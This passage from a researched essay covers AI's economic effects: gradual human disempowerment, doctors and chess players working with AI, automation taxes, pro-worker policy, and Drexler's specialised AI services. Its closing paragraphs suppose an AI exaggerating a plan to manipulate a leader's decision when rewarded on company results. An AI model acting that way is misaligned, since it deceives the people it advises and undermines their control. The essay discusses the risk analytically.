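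Another objection in the critique is that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. A well-designed AI might well run a country better than any parliament. But people who had handed over power would need a way to take it back if they turned out to be wrong about the AI, and whether they could keep one is disputed.

### Would people act in time?

This loss of control would be slow, so people could see it happening and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they will understand the problem much better once it has begun, have powerful AI to help them, and have an overwhelming incentive to act if everyone is losing. By this reasoning, a sudden takeover is more urgent, because nobody could respond afterwards.

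Duvenaud told Wiblin he expects voters to try to keep control and fail. He predicts that every politician will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but that competition with other countries will leave them no workable way to do it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that stopping companies from using AI would be much harder than stopping a few of them from developing it, because every firm and individual would be tempted to break the rules.

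In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse. People might therefore have the most leverage while the problem still seems speculative, and start to lose it when the evidence becomes clear. They could still vote for change then, but without the threat of a strike to support their demands.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adapt slowly and are rightly careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control. When machines took over much manual labour, many workers moved to operating and monitoring them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more jobs will likewise consist of controlling AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to pay for this work,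 since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes.

Employment figures have been stable so far, which fits their account. AI's rapid progress on freelance projects doesn't refute it, because they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations adopt it. But their commercial argument depends on AI making mistakes that people can catch. As mistakes become rarer, a company saves more by dismissing the supervisors, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force it to do so. Humans could also remain in control with very few people needed to supervise. If one person supervised AI doing the work of a thousand people, the state would still need that person but would have little reason to fear a strike by the other 999.

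### How likely is it, and what would it look like?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely people are to lose collective control. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but that figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some of their influence gradually and then lose control of AI more suddenly.

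Researchers could at least track whether the process has begun. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. They would also track the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would need careful interpretation, since laws, for example, were growing more complicated long before AI.

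Drago and Laine suggest a simpler test: whether rich countries come to rely on taxes from AI companies as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes provided 11.5% in 2022. Governments already publish the figures needed for this test.

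## Do people add anything once AI is better than they are?

The hope that AI will assist people instead of replacing them depends partly on AI making mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a machine working alone must be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes because an expert decides what to do with its advice.

This may help explain why American employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used Claude as a complement. But many employers would accept AI that is less than "nearly flawless", because the people it might replace make mistakes too. An employer can compare the AI's work with theirs, and then see whether the results improve when one of them checks the AI's work. As AI's errors become rare, whether checking helps depends on whether people can still find them.

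### How much can a less accurate person add?

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a woman does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 2. They disagree on the remaining 26. The AI is right on 18 of those and the woman on the other 8. Suppose also that she makes the final choice whenever they disagree.

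If she always chose correctly, the pair would get 98 questions right. But she has to choose correctly in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%, just to match the AI alone. This is hard because she has already reached her own answer, and when she and the AI disagree, she is wrong more than twice as often as it is.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI right | Woman right | Correct choices needed to match AI | Most the pair can gain over AI |
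|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 16 points |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | 8 | 69% | 8 points |
| 95% | 23 | 19 | 4 | 83% | 4 points |
| 99% | 20.6 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 96% | 0.8 points |

A gain of 0.8 points could still be worth paying for. Across a million medical scans, it would mean 8,000 more correct diagnoses. But a doctor with the woman's accuracy would disagree with the AI on about 206,000 of those scans. Even if she chose correctly in 90% of these cases, the pair would make about 12,600 more mistakes than the AI alone.

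In practice, people and AI often find the same questions hard, so the person can correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. Someone who specialised in the AI's weak points could add more than the table suggests, but they could never raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, which is one percentage point for an AI that is right 99% of the time.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this example in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, look at an AI's answer and its sources, and then decide whether to change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

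In 219 cases, either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. The doctors ended up with the correct answer in 141 of these cases (64%), while the AI had it in 171 (78%). Only the doctor was right at first in the other 48, fewer than the 65 or so we would expect if the doctors' mistakes and the AI's were unrelated.

The AI's sources made doctors more likely to accept its mistakes. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The sample is small, but it suggests that showing people evidence so they can check an AI may also make them defer to it when they shouldn't. The AI in the study was based on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that clinics can run themselves. A version based on GPT-5 got 93% right on the larger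 set of questions, so doctors would have had even less to correct.

### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

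The results depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as text or an image, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, although this difference could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, since a person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

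The result also depended on whether people or AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people become worse at supervising AI as it overtakes them.

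Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a system of AI agents they built to find new studies of generative AI and extract their results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, and the results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The system also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

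Teams of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This fits the idea that choosing between two complete answers is a poor use of a person, but the studies in which teams divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who didn't have it.

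Doctors have since got more out of AI, but they still do worse with its help than AI does alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports a trial in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Their plans were better with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but not as good as those of leading models working alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case and left out many of its good suggestions.

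If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or GPT-5.4's alone. So the doctors did think of things that the AI missed. But combining two lists takes no medical judgement, and the second list could come from another AI. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies checking each other's work did better than models from a single company reviewing their own, although the gains depended on a strong model making the final decision.

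Changing when the AI gives its opinion doesn't seem to make doctors with AI reliably better than the AI alone either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but did not reliably beat the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed data from six clinical settings and found that in all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

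They found the opposite on a set of programming tasks designed for collaboration. An AI agent alone completed 0.67% of them, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. People add a lot when the AI can barely do the job alone, but tasks chosen to require collaboration are a poor guide to ordinary programming. The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down doesn't settle whether people add anything to a better AI, because it compared developers with and without AI and didn't test an AI working alone. It also had only 16 participants, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes.

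### Chess teams

Chess players have worked for much longer with machines that are better than they are. Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that pairing people with computers was meant to produce the highest level of chess ever played.

For a while, people working with chess programs seemed to play better than programs alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that let players use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster who had a strong human partner and computers of his own. Hydra, a powerful chess computer that competed without human help, had already been eliminated.

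People in these teams usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). They mostly didn't contribute their own ideas about chess. Two amateurs could evidently choose between programs better than grandmasters could.

Their advantage didn't last long. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the qualifying round of the sixth such event, held two years later. About half of the 112 entrants let their programs play automatically. A program running on 32 processors came first, and five of the ten qualifiers had no human choosing the moves. None of the grandmasters qualified, and the ZackS entry came 54th.

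Human help may still have had some value in chess between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program to judge games from those years. Teams of people and computers produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than that of computers playing alone.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he beat Russia's champion in 2017 with a move that both people and programs had overlooked. Neural network programs then made such discoveries much rarer. In the world final, Edwards won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In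 another game he saw a slow plan that he thought would win, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules count as a draw.

The next world final ended in August 2025, after nearly three years. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of its 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins only because one player had died, and the ten opponents credited with those wins shared the title. Nobody in the final contributed enough to beat a living opponent, though the draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, since good play by both sides usually leads to a draw. People are no longer needed to choose between programs either, the job at which the amateurs had excelled in 2005, because Marginal Revolution reports that another program now does it.

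### Contributions that don't depend on being more accurate

In chess, everyone agrees on the aim, both players can see the whole board, and nobody gets hurt if a move is bad. Most other decisions differ in all three respects, so people still have something to contribute even if AI is more accurate.

People can still say which outcomes they want. An AI may predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with each treatment, but that doesn't settle whether a few more months are worth the side effects. The patient's answer counts because it is her life, even if she is bad at predicting outcomes. But this contribution rarely creates a job, since patients aren't paid for it.

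People may also know something that the AI doesn't. A daughter might know that her father has stopped taking his pills, which would change even a perfect AI's advice. Experiments tend to leave out such knowledge. Wu and colleagues, for example, added missing details to their cases so that everyone had enough information. A doctor who examines and questions a real patient may therefore add more than the experiments suggest.

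However, the daughter can tell the AI about the pills and let it work out what follows, instead of overruling it. Cameras, sensors and better records could also supply much of what only people know today. The imaginary "Automator" for aircraft maintenance would use its sensors this way. People would still be needed for facts that nobody wants to record, or that a patient will tell only to someone she trusts.

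Finally, a person can take responsibility. If the law or public opinion requires a human to answer for a decision, employers can't use AI alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. The experiments are encouraging here, because people usually do better with AI. But it may not take many people to answer for decisions. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to stop having clinicians review every AI recommendation and instead have them oversee and audit the AI systems, partly because nobody could keep up with the volume.

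Responsibility can also conflict with accuracy. A doctor who will take the blame for the AI's mistakes has good reason to overrule it whenever she disagrees. In the example of an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would be wrong in about 96% of those disagreements. If she never overrules it, her patients get more accurate decisions, but she answers for decisions she had no part in.

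## Why is AI built to replace people rather than assist them?

The way an AI system is designed partly determines what people can add to it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine would pass if nobody could tell its answers from a person's. Many researchers have since treated matching people as the goal of AI. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that this goal could leave most people without power and with no way to get it back.

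### The Turing Trap

The trap works by weakening workers' bargaining power. Much of what a worker knows exists only in her head, where nobody else can own it. If only one mechanic knows why a certain engine keeps failing, she can ask for higher pay and some say in how the workshop runs. Once software contains that knowledge, a company can own and copy it, and the mechanic has less to bargain with. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely. But most people would then depend on whoever controlled the machines for their income, and could do little if the payments stopped.

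He also thinks imitation creates less wealth than people expect. He imagines that Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, had automated all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free clay pots, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, not from cheaper versions of old ones.

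Researchers still like to copy human abilities, because a task that people already do is known to be possible and useful. Benchmarks encourage this. For instance, a tool that makes human freelancers better at their work does not raise a developer's score on the Remote Labor Index.

Managers also favour replacing people because labour is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget, and a machine that takes over one existing task is easy to test. Redesigning the whole business is harder but can be worth much more. Brynjolfsson points out that Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

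Governments add to the problem by taxing work more heavily than machines. Suppose two companies each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the company with employees also brings in payroll taxes and income tax on wages. Companies also spend too little on training because competitors can hire the people they train. Brynjolfsson thinks governments should make up the difference.

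He would tax the two companies more equally, support training, and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for tasks no person could do alone. The new benchmarks look like the weakest of these remedies, because chess programs already play in ways no person would, and that has not made human partners useful to them.

### Which technologies are good for workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds, only one of which clearly fits this definition.

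| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cables | Falls | Falls |
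| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and install them | Rises | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A technician measures blood oxygen with a clip-on device instead of sending blood to a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

A better tool can leave the person using it worse off. Suppose an electrician earns $300 a day by installing 10 cables at $30 each. A new tool lets her install 20, but every other electrician has the tool too. If the price falls to $12 a cable, she earns $240 a day.

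New tasks avoid this problem because nobody is doing them yet. The job title "data scientist" is less than twenty years old, but in 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. Since 1980, automation has mostly taken factory and office jobs, while much of the new work has been for professionals and managers.

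The imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how hard it is to design a tool that only helps. The Automator, which lets an untrained worker do the job, is plainly automation. The Assistant is a mixed case because it helps experienced mechanics with rare and complex faults but also lets beginners do work that only veterans could do before. Acemoglu and colleagues add a third tool, "Liftoff", which trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work today, so the tool doesn't make existing expertise less valuable. They admit that such cases may be rare, and that the mechanics Liftoff trains might object if a later version made it easier for others to join them.

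Employers can also use similar technology in opposite ways. A start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest developed an AI assistant that guides cleaners, many of them with disabilities, through their work orders and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same, and say the two tools differ in purpose. They can't predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

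### Why might companies neglect tools that help workers?

If AI tools that assist workers make them more productive, companies ought to want those tools. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies neglect them. They have only anecdotal evidence of this neglect, but their explanations for it are more specific.

One reason is that an employer may automate to weaken its workers' bargaining position, even when the machine is wasteful. Suppose a team makes goods worth $1,000 and earns $600 because only its members know how to make them. Elsewhere they could earn only $300. A machine that does the work for $500 raises the owners' profit from $400 to $500. The owners gain $100 but the workers lose $300, so the economy is $200 worse off, because it spends $500 on a machine to replace workers whose labour is worth only $300 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation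 at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

Developers may also find it hard to move away from automation. The leading AI companies know how to build and sell it, and start-ups that hope to sell to them, or be bought by them, have reason to do the same. Many computer scientists regard AGI as the highest goal of their field. Some workers may make change harder by resisting tools that require them to learn new skills.

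*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another possible market failure, proposed by Falk and Tsoukalas. A firm that lays someone off saves the whole wage, but most of the spending the worker then cuts would have gone to other firms. Firms may therefore automate more than is good for them collectively. This argument holds only if the worker doesn't soon find another job that pays as well.

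Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies for the United States:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage tools that support nurses and teachers.
2. Bring more AI experts into government.
3. Fund research on how AI can work well with people.
4. Let designs compete for prizes instead of specifying a product in advance.
5. Tax investment in workers and in machines more equally.
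6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
7. Give workers a voice in how companies develop and use AI.
8. Give people more legal control over AI trained on their work.
9. Loosen licensing rules, so that nurses with good tools, for example, can do more of what doctors do.

### Do taxes favour machines?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of machines sooner.

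Taxing labor more heavily than machines can lead a company to replace a worker. Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 in take-home pay. With a 30% tax, she costs her employer $100. If a machine can do the job for $95, the employer buys the machine, even though the worker would be much cheaper if neither were taxed. The company saves only 5%, and she loses her job. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo call this "so-so automation" because it displaces people without making the economy much more productive.

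In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by 4%. If the government couldn't change those rates, it could tax automation so that firms automated a task only when doing so cut the task's cost by more than about 10%. The machine in the example wouldn't save that much, so the firm wouldn't use it. The automation tax would raise employment by 1.1%.

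Critics dispute almost every part of this. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel argues that the 5% figure mostly reflects timing. Companies have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, and a 2025 tax law lets them do the same for equipment and research. He calls this equal treatment, not a subsidy. He cites estimates that most investment is taxed at 25% to 35% when taxes on both companies and investors are counted, compared with an average federal rate of 17% on labour.

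Michel adds that workers probably bear most of the payroll tax through lower pay. If the worker in the example accepted $60 instead of $70, she would cost her employer about $86, which is less than the machine would cost.

The economist Eric Zwick, who commented on the original study, questions its assumption that the supply of capital responds only weakly to tax. The study uses an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that capital grows by 0.65% when investors keep 1% more of their return. Zwick cites research that found values between 6 and 14, which would make high taxes on capital much more damaging. He still considers the fall in the tax burden on capital fairly uncontroversial, so the direction of the change is better established than the size of the gap.

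A tax on automation would also be hard to administer. Lawrence Katz, another commentator, observes that a tax office can distinguish software from a building, but can't distinguish software that replaces workers from software that helps them. Companies would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. Zwick expects the tax to create a lot of work for accountants.

American tax policy provides a partial test of whether cheaper machines reduce employment, because the government has repeatedly let companies deduct the cost of new equipment faster. Zwick reports that companies bought more equipment as a result, and that local employment stayed the same or rose. One study found that companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, so the policy may have changed who got the jobs. Most of the machines could do far less than today's AI, so they tended to need people to run them.

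The Tax Foundation, an American tax policy group, makes a related objection about self-checkout machines. Even if the machines do not make cashiers more productive, they free cashiers to do other useful work. This is reasonable as long as there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

### Can automating one person's task help others?

In *The Turing Transformation*, a Brookings policy brief, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that the distinction between replacing and assisting people is misleading because AI that replaces one worker often assists another.

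Their best example is taxi driving. London taxi drivers typically spend three or four years memorising the city's streets for a test called "the Knowledge". Free phone maps now give everyone the same ability. This hurt taxi drivers, but it let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, American drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But many of the newcomers presumably preferred driving to their other options.

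Agrawal and colleagues model this with a job that combines a task needing a rare skill and a task anyone can do. Suppose 100 people have the rare skill and earn $1,000 a week, while 200 others earn $500 a week in other jobs. Once an AI takes over the skilled task, all 300 people can do the job, and each produces $840 a week after the cost of the AI. If competition between employers raises pay to that level, the specialists lose $160 each, the others gain $340 each, and total pay rises from $200,000 to $252,000.

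The result depends on whether people outside the occupation can benefit. If everyone already had the rare skill, the AI would have nobody new to help, and even the threat of using it could lower pay. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep the gains.

Brynjolfsson wants AI to do things that no person can do. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that personal computers and the internet did such things, but mainly raised the pay of highly educated people, while many workers in the middle lost out. They therefore suggest that engineers should look for skills that earn unusually high pay and build machines that give those skills to everyone else.

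Whether others gain also depends on the law. If AI could diagnose patients, many of America's three million registered nurses might take on work that only doctors do now. But licensing rules could stop them, and the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners a larger role. The ninth policy on the list above would therefore help the people Agrawal and colleagues have in mind.

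The taxi example has since become less encouraging. Software took over navigation, which opened driving work to millions of people, but driverless taxis are now spreading through American cities. Once AI can do both tasks in the model, newcomers lose their work along with the specialists.

### Can anyone know in advance what will help workers?

Gans, who co-wrote the taxi argument, attacked the idea of pro-worker AI more directly in a 2026 response to Acemoglu and colleagues. Expertise earns a high wage partly because few people have it, so a technology that spreads expertise can make it less valuable. Gans points out that universal education took away the wage premium people once earned for being able to read and write, but hardly anyone would call education bad for workers.

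He also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will meet the definition. An AI that helps teachers adapt their lessons might lead schools to hire more teachers. It might also let less skilled people teach well, which would put downward pressure on teachers' pay. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, gives examples of failed predictions. Cash machines seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service.

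Past policies suggest that Gans is right about the difficulty. When American regulators limited car emissions in the 1970s, carmakers fitted catalytic converters, and inspectors could measure the exhaust, but they can't measure how software will affect wages in ten years. In 2009 Congress began to pay hospitals to adopt electronic health records and to penalise those that did not. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this as proof that government can shape technology in medicine, but the policy mainly sped up the adoption of existing technology and didn't steer inventors towards tools that would make nurses more valuable.

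Governments can still set goals they can check. Public insurance pays for nearly half of American health care, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Public buyers could require tools that leave the choice of treatment to a nurse or let a teacher reject a lesson plan. This would protect workers' role in these decisions without anyone having to forecast their wages, though it would not guarantee that hospitals and schools kept hiring.

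Gans also asks what market failure justifies steering AI at all. A good answer seems to be that some employers buy wasteful machines to weaken their workers' position. But few of the nine policies address that problem directly, so his objection is stronger against the policies than against the diagnosis.

### Is full automation inevitable?

A more radical objection is that none of these choices matters in the long run. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. Mechanize, which published the essay, is a start-up whose stated aim is "full automation of all work" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

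Their evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact also developed many of the same things, such as writing, metallurgy and irrigation. They conclude that if an invention is possible and useful, somebody will make it, so a company or country that refuses will only fall behind.

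Barnett and colleagues apply this to AI with the example of cleaning a room. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, so her time limits how many rooms she can clean. A company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Assistive AI may do well while machines are limited, but they expect machines that work alone to outcompete it eventually. They welcome this because they think it would bring great wealth and medical cures that lengthen billions of lives.

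History gives some support to the view that governments struggle to stop a technology from spreading. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and promote devices with a back door for the government. The effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

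Societies have held back some technologies, however. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, and no country has developed human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. By this reasoning, governments can redirect a technology when a substitute is nearly as good. Catalytic converters fit this pattern because people could still drive cars that had them.

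Steering AI toward assisting people would be easiest while AI that assists is almost as useful as AI that works alone. As long as AI makes mistakes that people can catch, a hospital may lose little by choosing a tool that supports its doctors. If the AI no longer needed the doctors, the hospital would lose much more by making the same choice. It is therefore more plausible that replacement is inevitable in the last stages of automation than in the next few years.

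Even if full automation eventually came, how it happened would still matter. Bell and Gray's same-day telephone filings suggest that somebody would have invented the telephone, but they do not determine who should own the network or how fast it should grow. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, slower automation can keep wages from collapsing. A delay of a few decades could therefore affect most of a person's working life.

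Mechanize also has an interest in the outcome. According to its *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company's immediate goal is to supply the simulated environments that developers need to train AI for such work. The belief that automation is inevitable could help bring it about, because companies that expect AGI within a few years have little reason to invest in tools for workers.

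### Would these policies work if AI could do the new tasks too?

Acemoglu and colleagues hope that new tasks will provide work for people, but under full substitution AI could replace people in new tasks just as it could in old ones. An airline that needed spacecraft mechanics could give the work to AI and robots from the start instead of training its aircraft mechanics with Liftoff. Training subsidies would then prepare people for jobs in which they had no advantage.

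They answer that AGI is probably distant, although they cannot rule it out, and that it would be foolish to prepare for only one future. Since they published this in February 2026, AI has progressed rapidly on freelance projects, which makes their claim that AGI is distant less convincing, at least for work on a computer. Their second point still holds, since a tool that keeps nurses valuable for ten years does a lot of good even if something replaces them in the eleventh.

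The tax on automation would lose most of its effect if AI became much cheaper than workers. It works when the costs are close, such as when a worker costs $100 and a machine costs $95. If AI did the job for $5, a tax that only offset savings of less than 10% would make no difference. To save the worker's job, the tax would have to exceed $95, or 19 times the price of the AI.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which neither a tax on profits nor a basic income changes how much firms automate. Suppose a company would make $100 in profit with workers and $120 with AI. A 30% profits tax would leave it with $70 or $84, so it would still choose AI. A $25 charge for using AI would reverse the decision, because the company would then make only $95 with AI.

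Even if a tax cannot keep people in work, it can fund their support. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that redistribution could leave every group of workers better off as AI raises output. But in its model the money comes from workers whose pay AI has raised, and the necessary tax rate increases as AI improves. If AI could replace people in every task, there might be no such workers left to tax, and the money would have to come from another source.

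*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a tax on what people buy. A constant tax of this kind does not discourage investment, and it still raises money when wages shrink. In the long run it would reduce inequality, but by less than a tax on compute and robots.

Michel objects that a compute tax would raise too little and drive investment abroad. He cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in one year, and says that even taking all of it would not cover the US federal deficit. The objection about revenue would weaken if AI fully replaced human workers, because most income would then come from AI and robots. The risk of investment moving abroad would remain, and might grow.

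Redistribution also leaves people in the weak position that Brynjolfsson warned about. He compares it to free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. He writes that the winners broke that agreement as they gained power.

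## Can highly capable AI be built so that it cannot replace people?

Taxes, licensing rules and prizes change what companies gain from using AI. Some researchers would rather change the AI itself, so that it could be extremely useful without being able to replace people. They propose splitting AI into many specialised services, leaving out an ability that a replacement would need, building systems that predict but never act, or training AI to make its users more capable.

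Most of these ideas come from people who worry mainly about humanity losing control of AI, and only some of them also had jobs or friendships in mind. But a design that keeps AI under human control can still let the people in control use it to replace everyone else.

### Many services instead of one general system

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each provided by a system with a limited task, rather than the single mind with its own goals that people often imagine. One of its examples is a translation system, which turns one text into another and then stops. The system might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, because such knowledge improves translations, but it would not need plans about anything else. Making it more efficient would leave even less computing power for other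 things.

Services can also work together on larger jobs. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering system, one part discusses with the customer what to build, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. People oversee the process and choose among the results. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the range of services could grow until it covered everything an AGI could do. Drexler calls the idea comprehensive AI services, and says "comprehensive" effectively means the same as "general" in AGI.

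This design therefore does little to protect jobs, and Drexler himself expects "potentially thorough automation of human tasks". If ten services each took over four of the bookkeeper's 40 hours, she would have no work left, just as if one system had taken over all 40. She couldn't make a living coordinating the services either, because another service would do that.

However, specialised services might preserve people's authority over large decisions. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will lead people to hand over some tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile. But strategic decisions allow more time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader who chooses between them loses little time. She can also approve a fast response in advance. American planners, for example, have revised nuclear strategy over decades,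 yet it allows for immediate retaliation.

This argument is fairly convincing for presidents and chief executives, but it does not apply to the people who carry out their decisions. A president could carefully choose between options while AI services replaced every soldier and official who might have refused an order.

The leader's choice also means little if the AI manipulates her. Imagine a plan that would earn a company $1 million. The company has a 50% chance of adopting the plan if the AI describes it honestly, and a 90% chance if the AI exaggerates. If developers reward the AI for the company's actual results, the AI has a reason to exaggerate, because doing so raises the company's expected earnings by $400,000. If they reward it only for how well the plan would work once adopted, exaggerating doesn't increase its reward. Drexler recommends the second kind of reward, but he warns that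 developers who compete for customers may still sell whatever advice people find most appealing.

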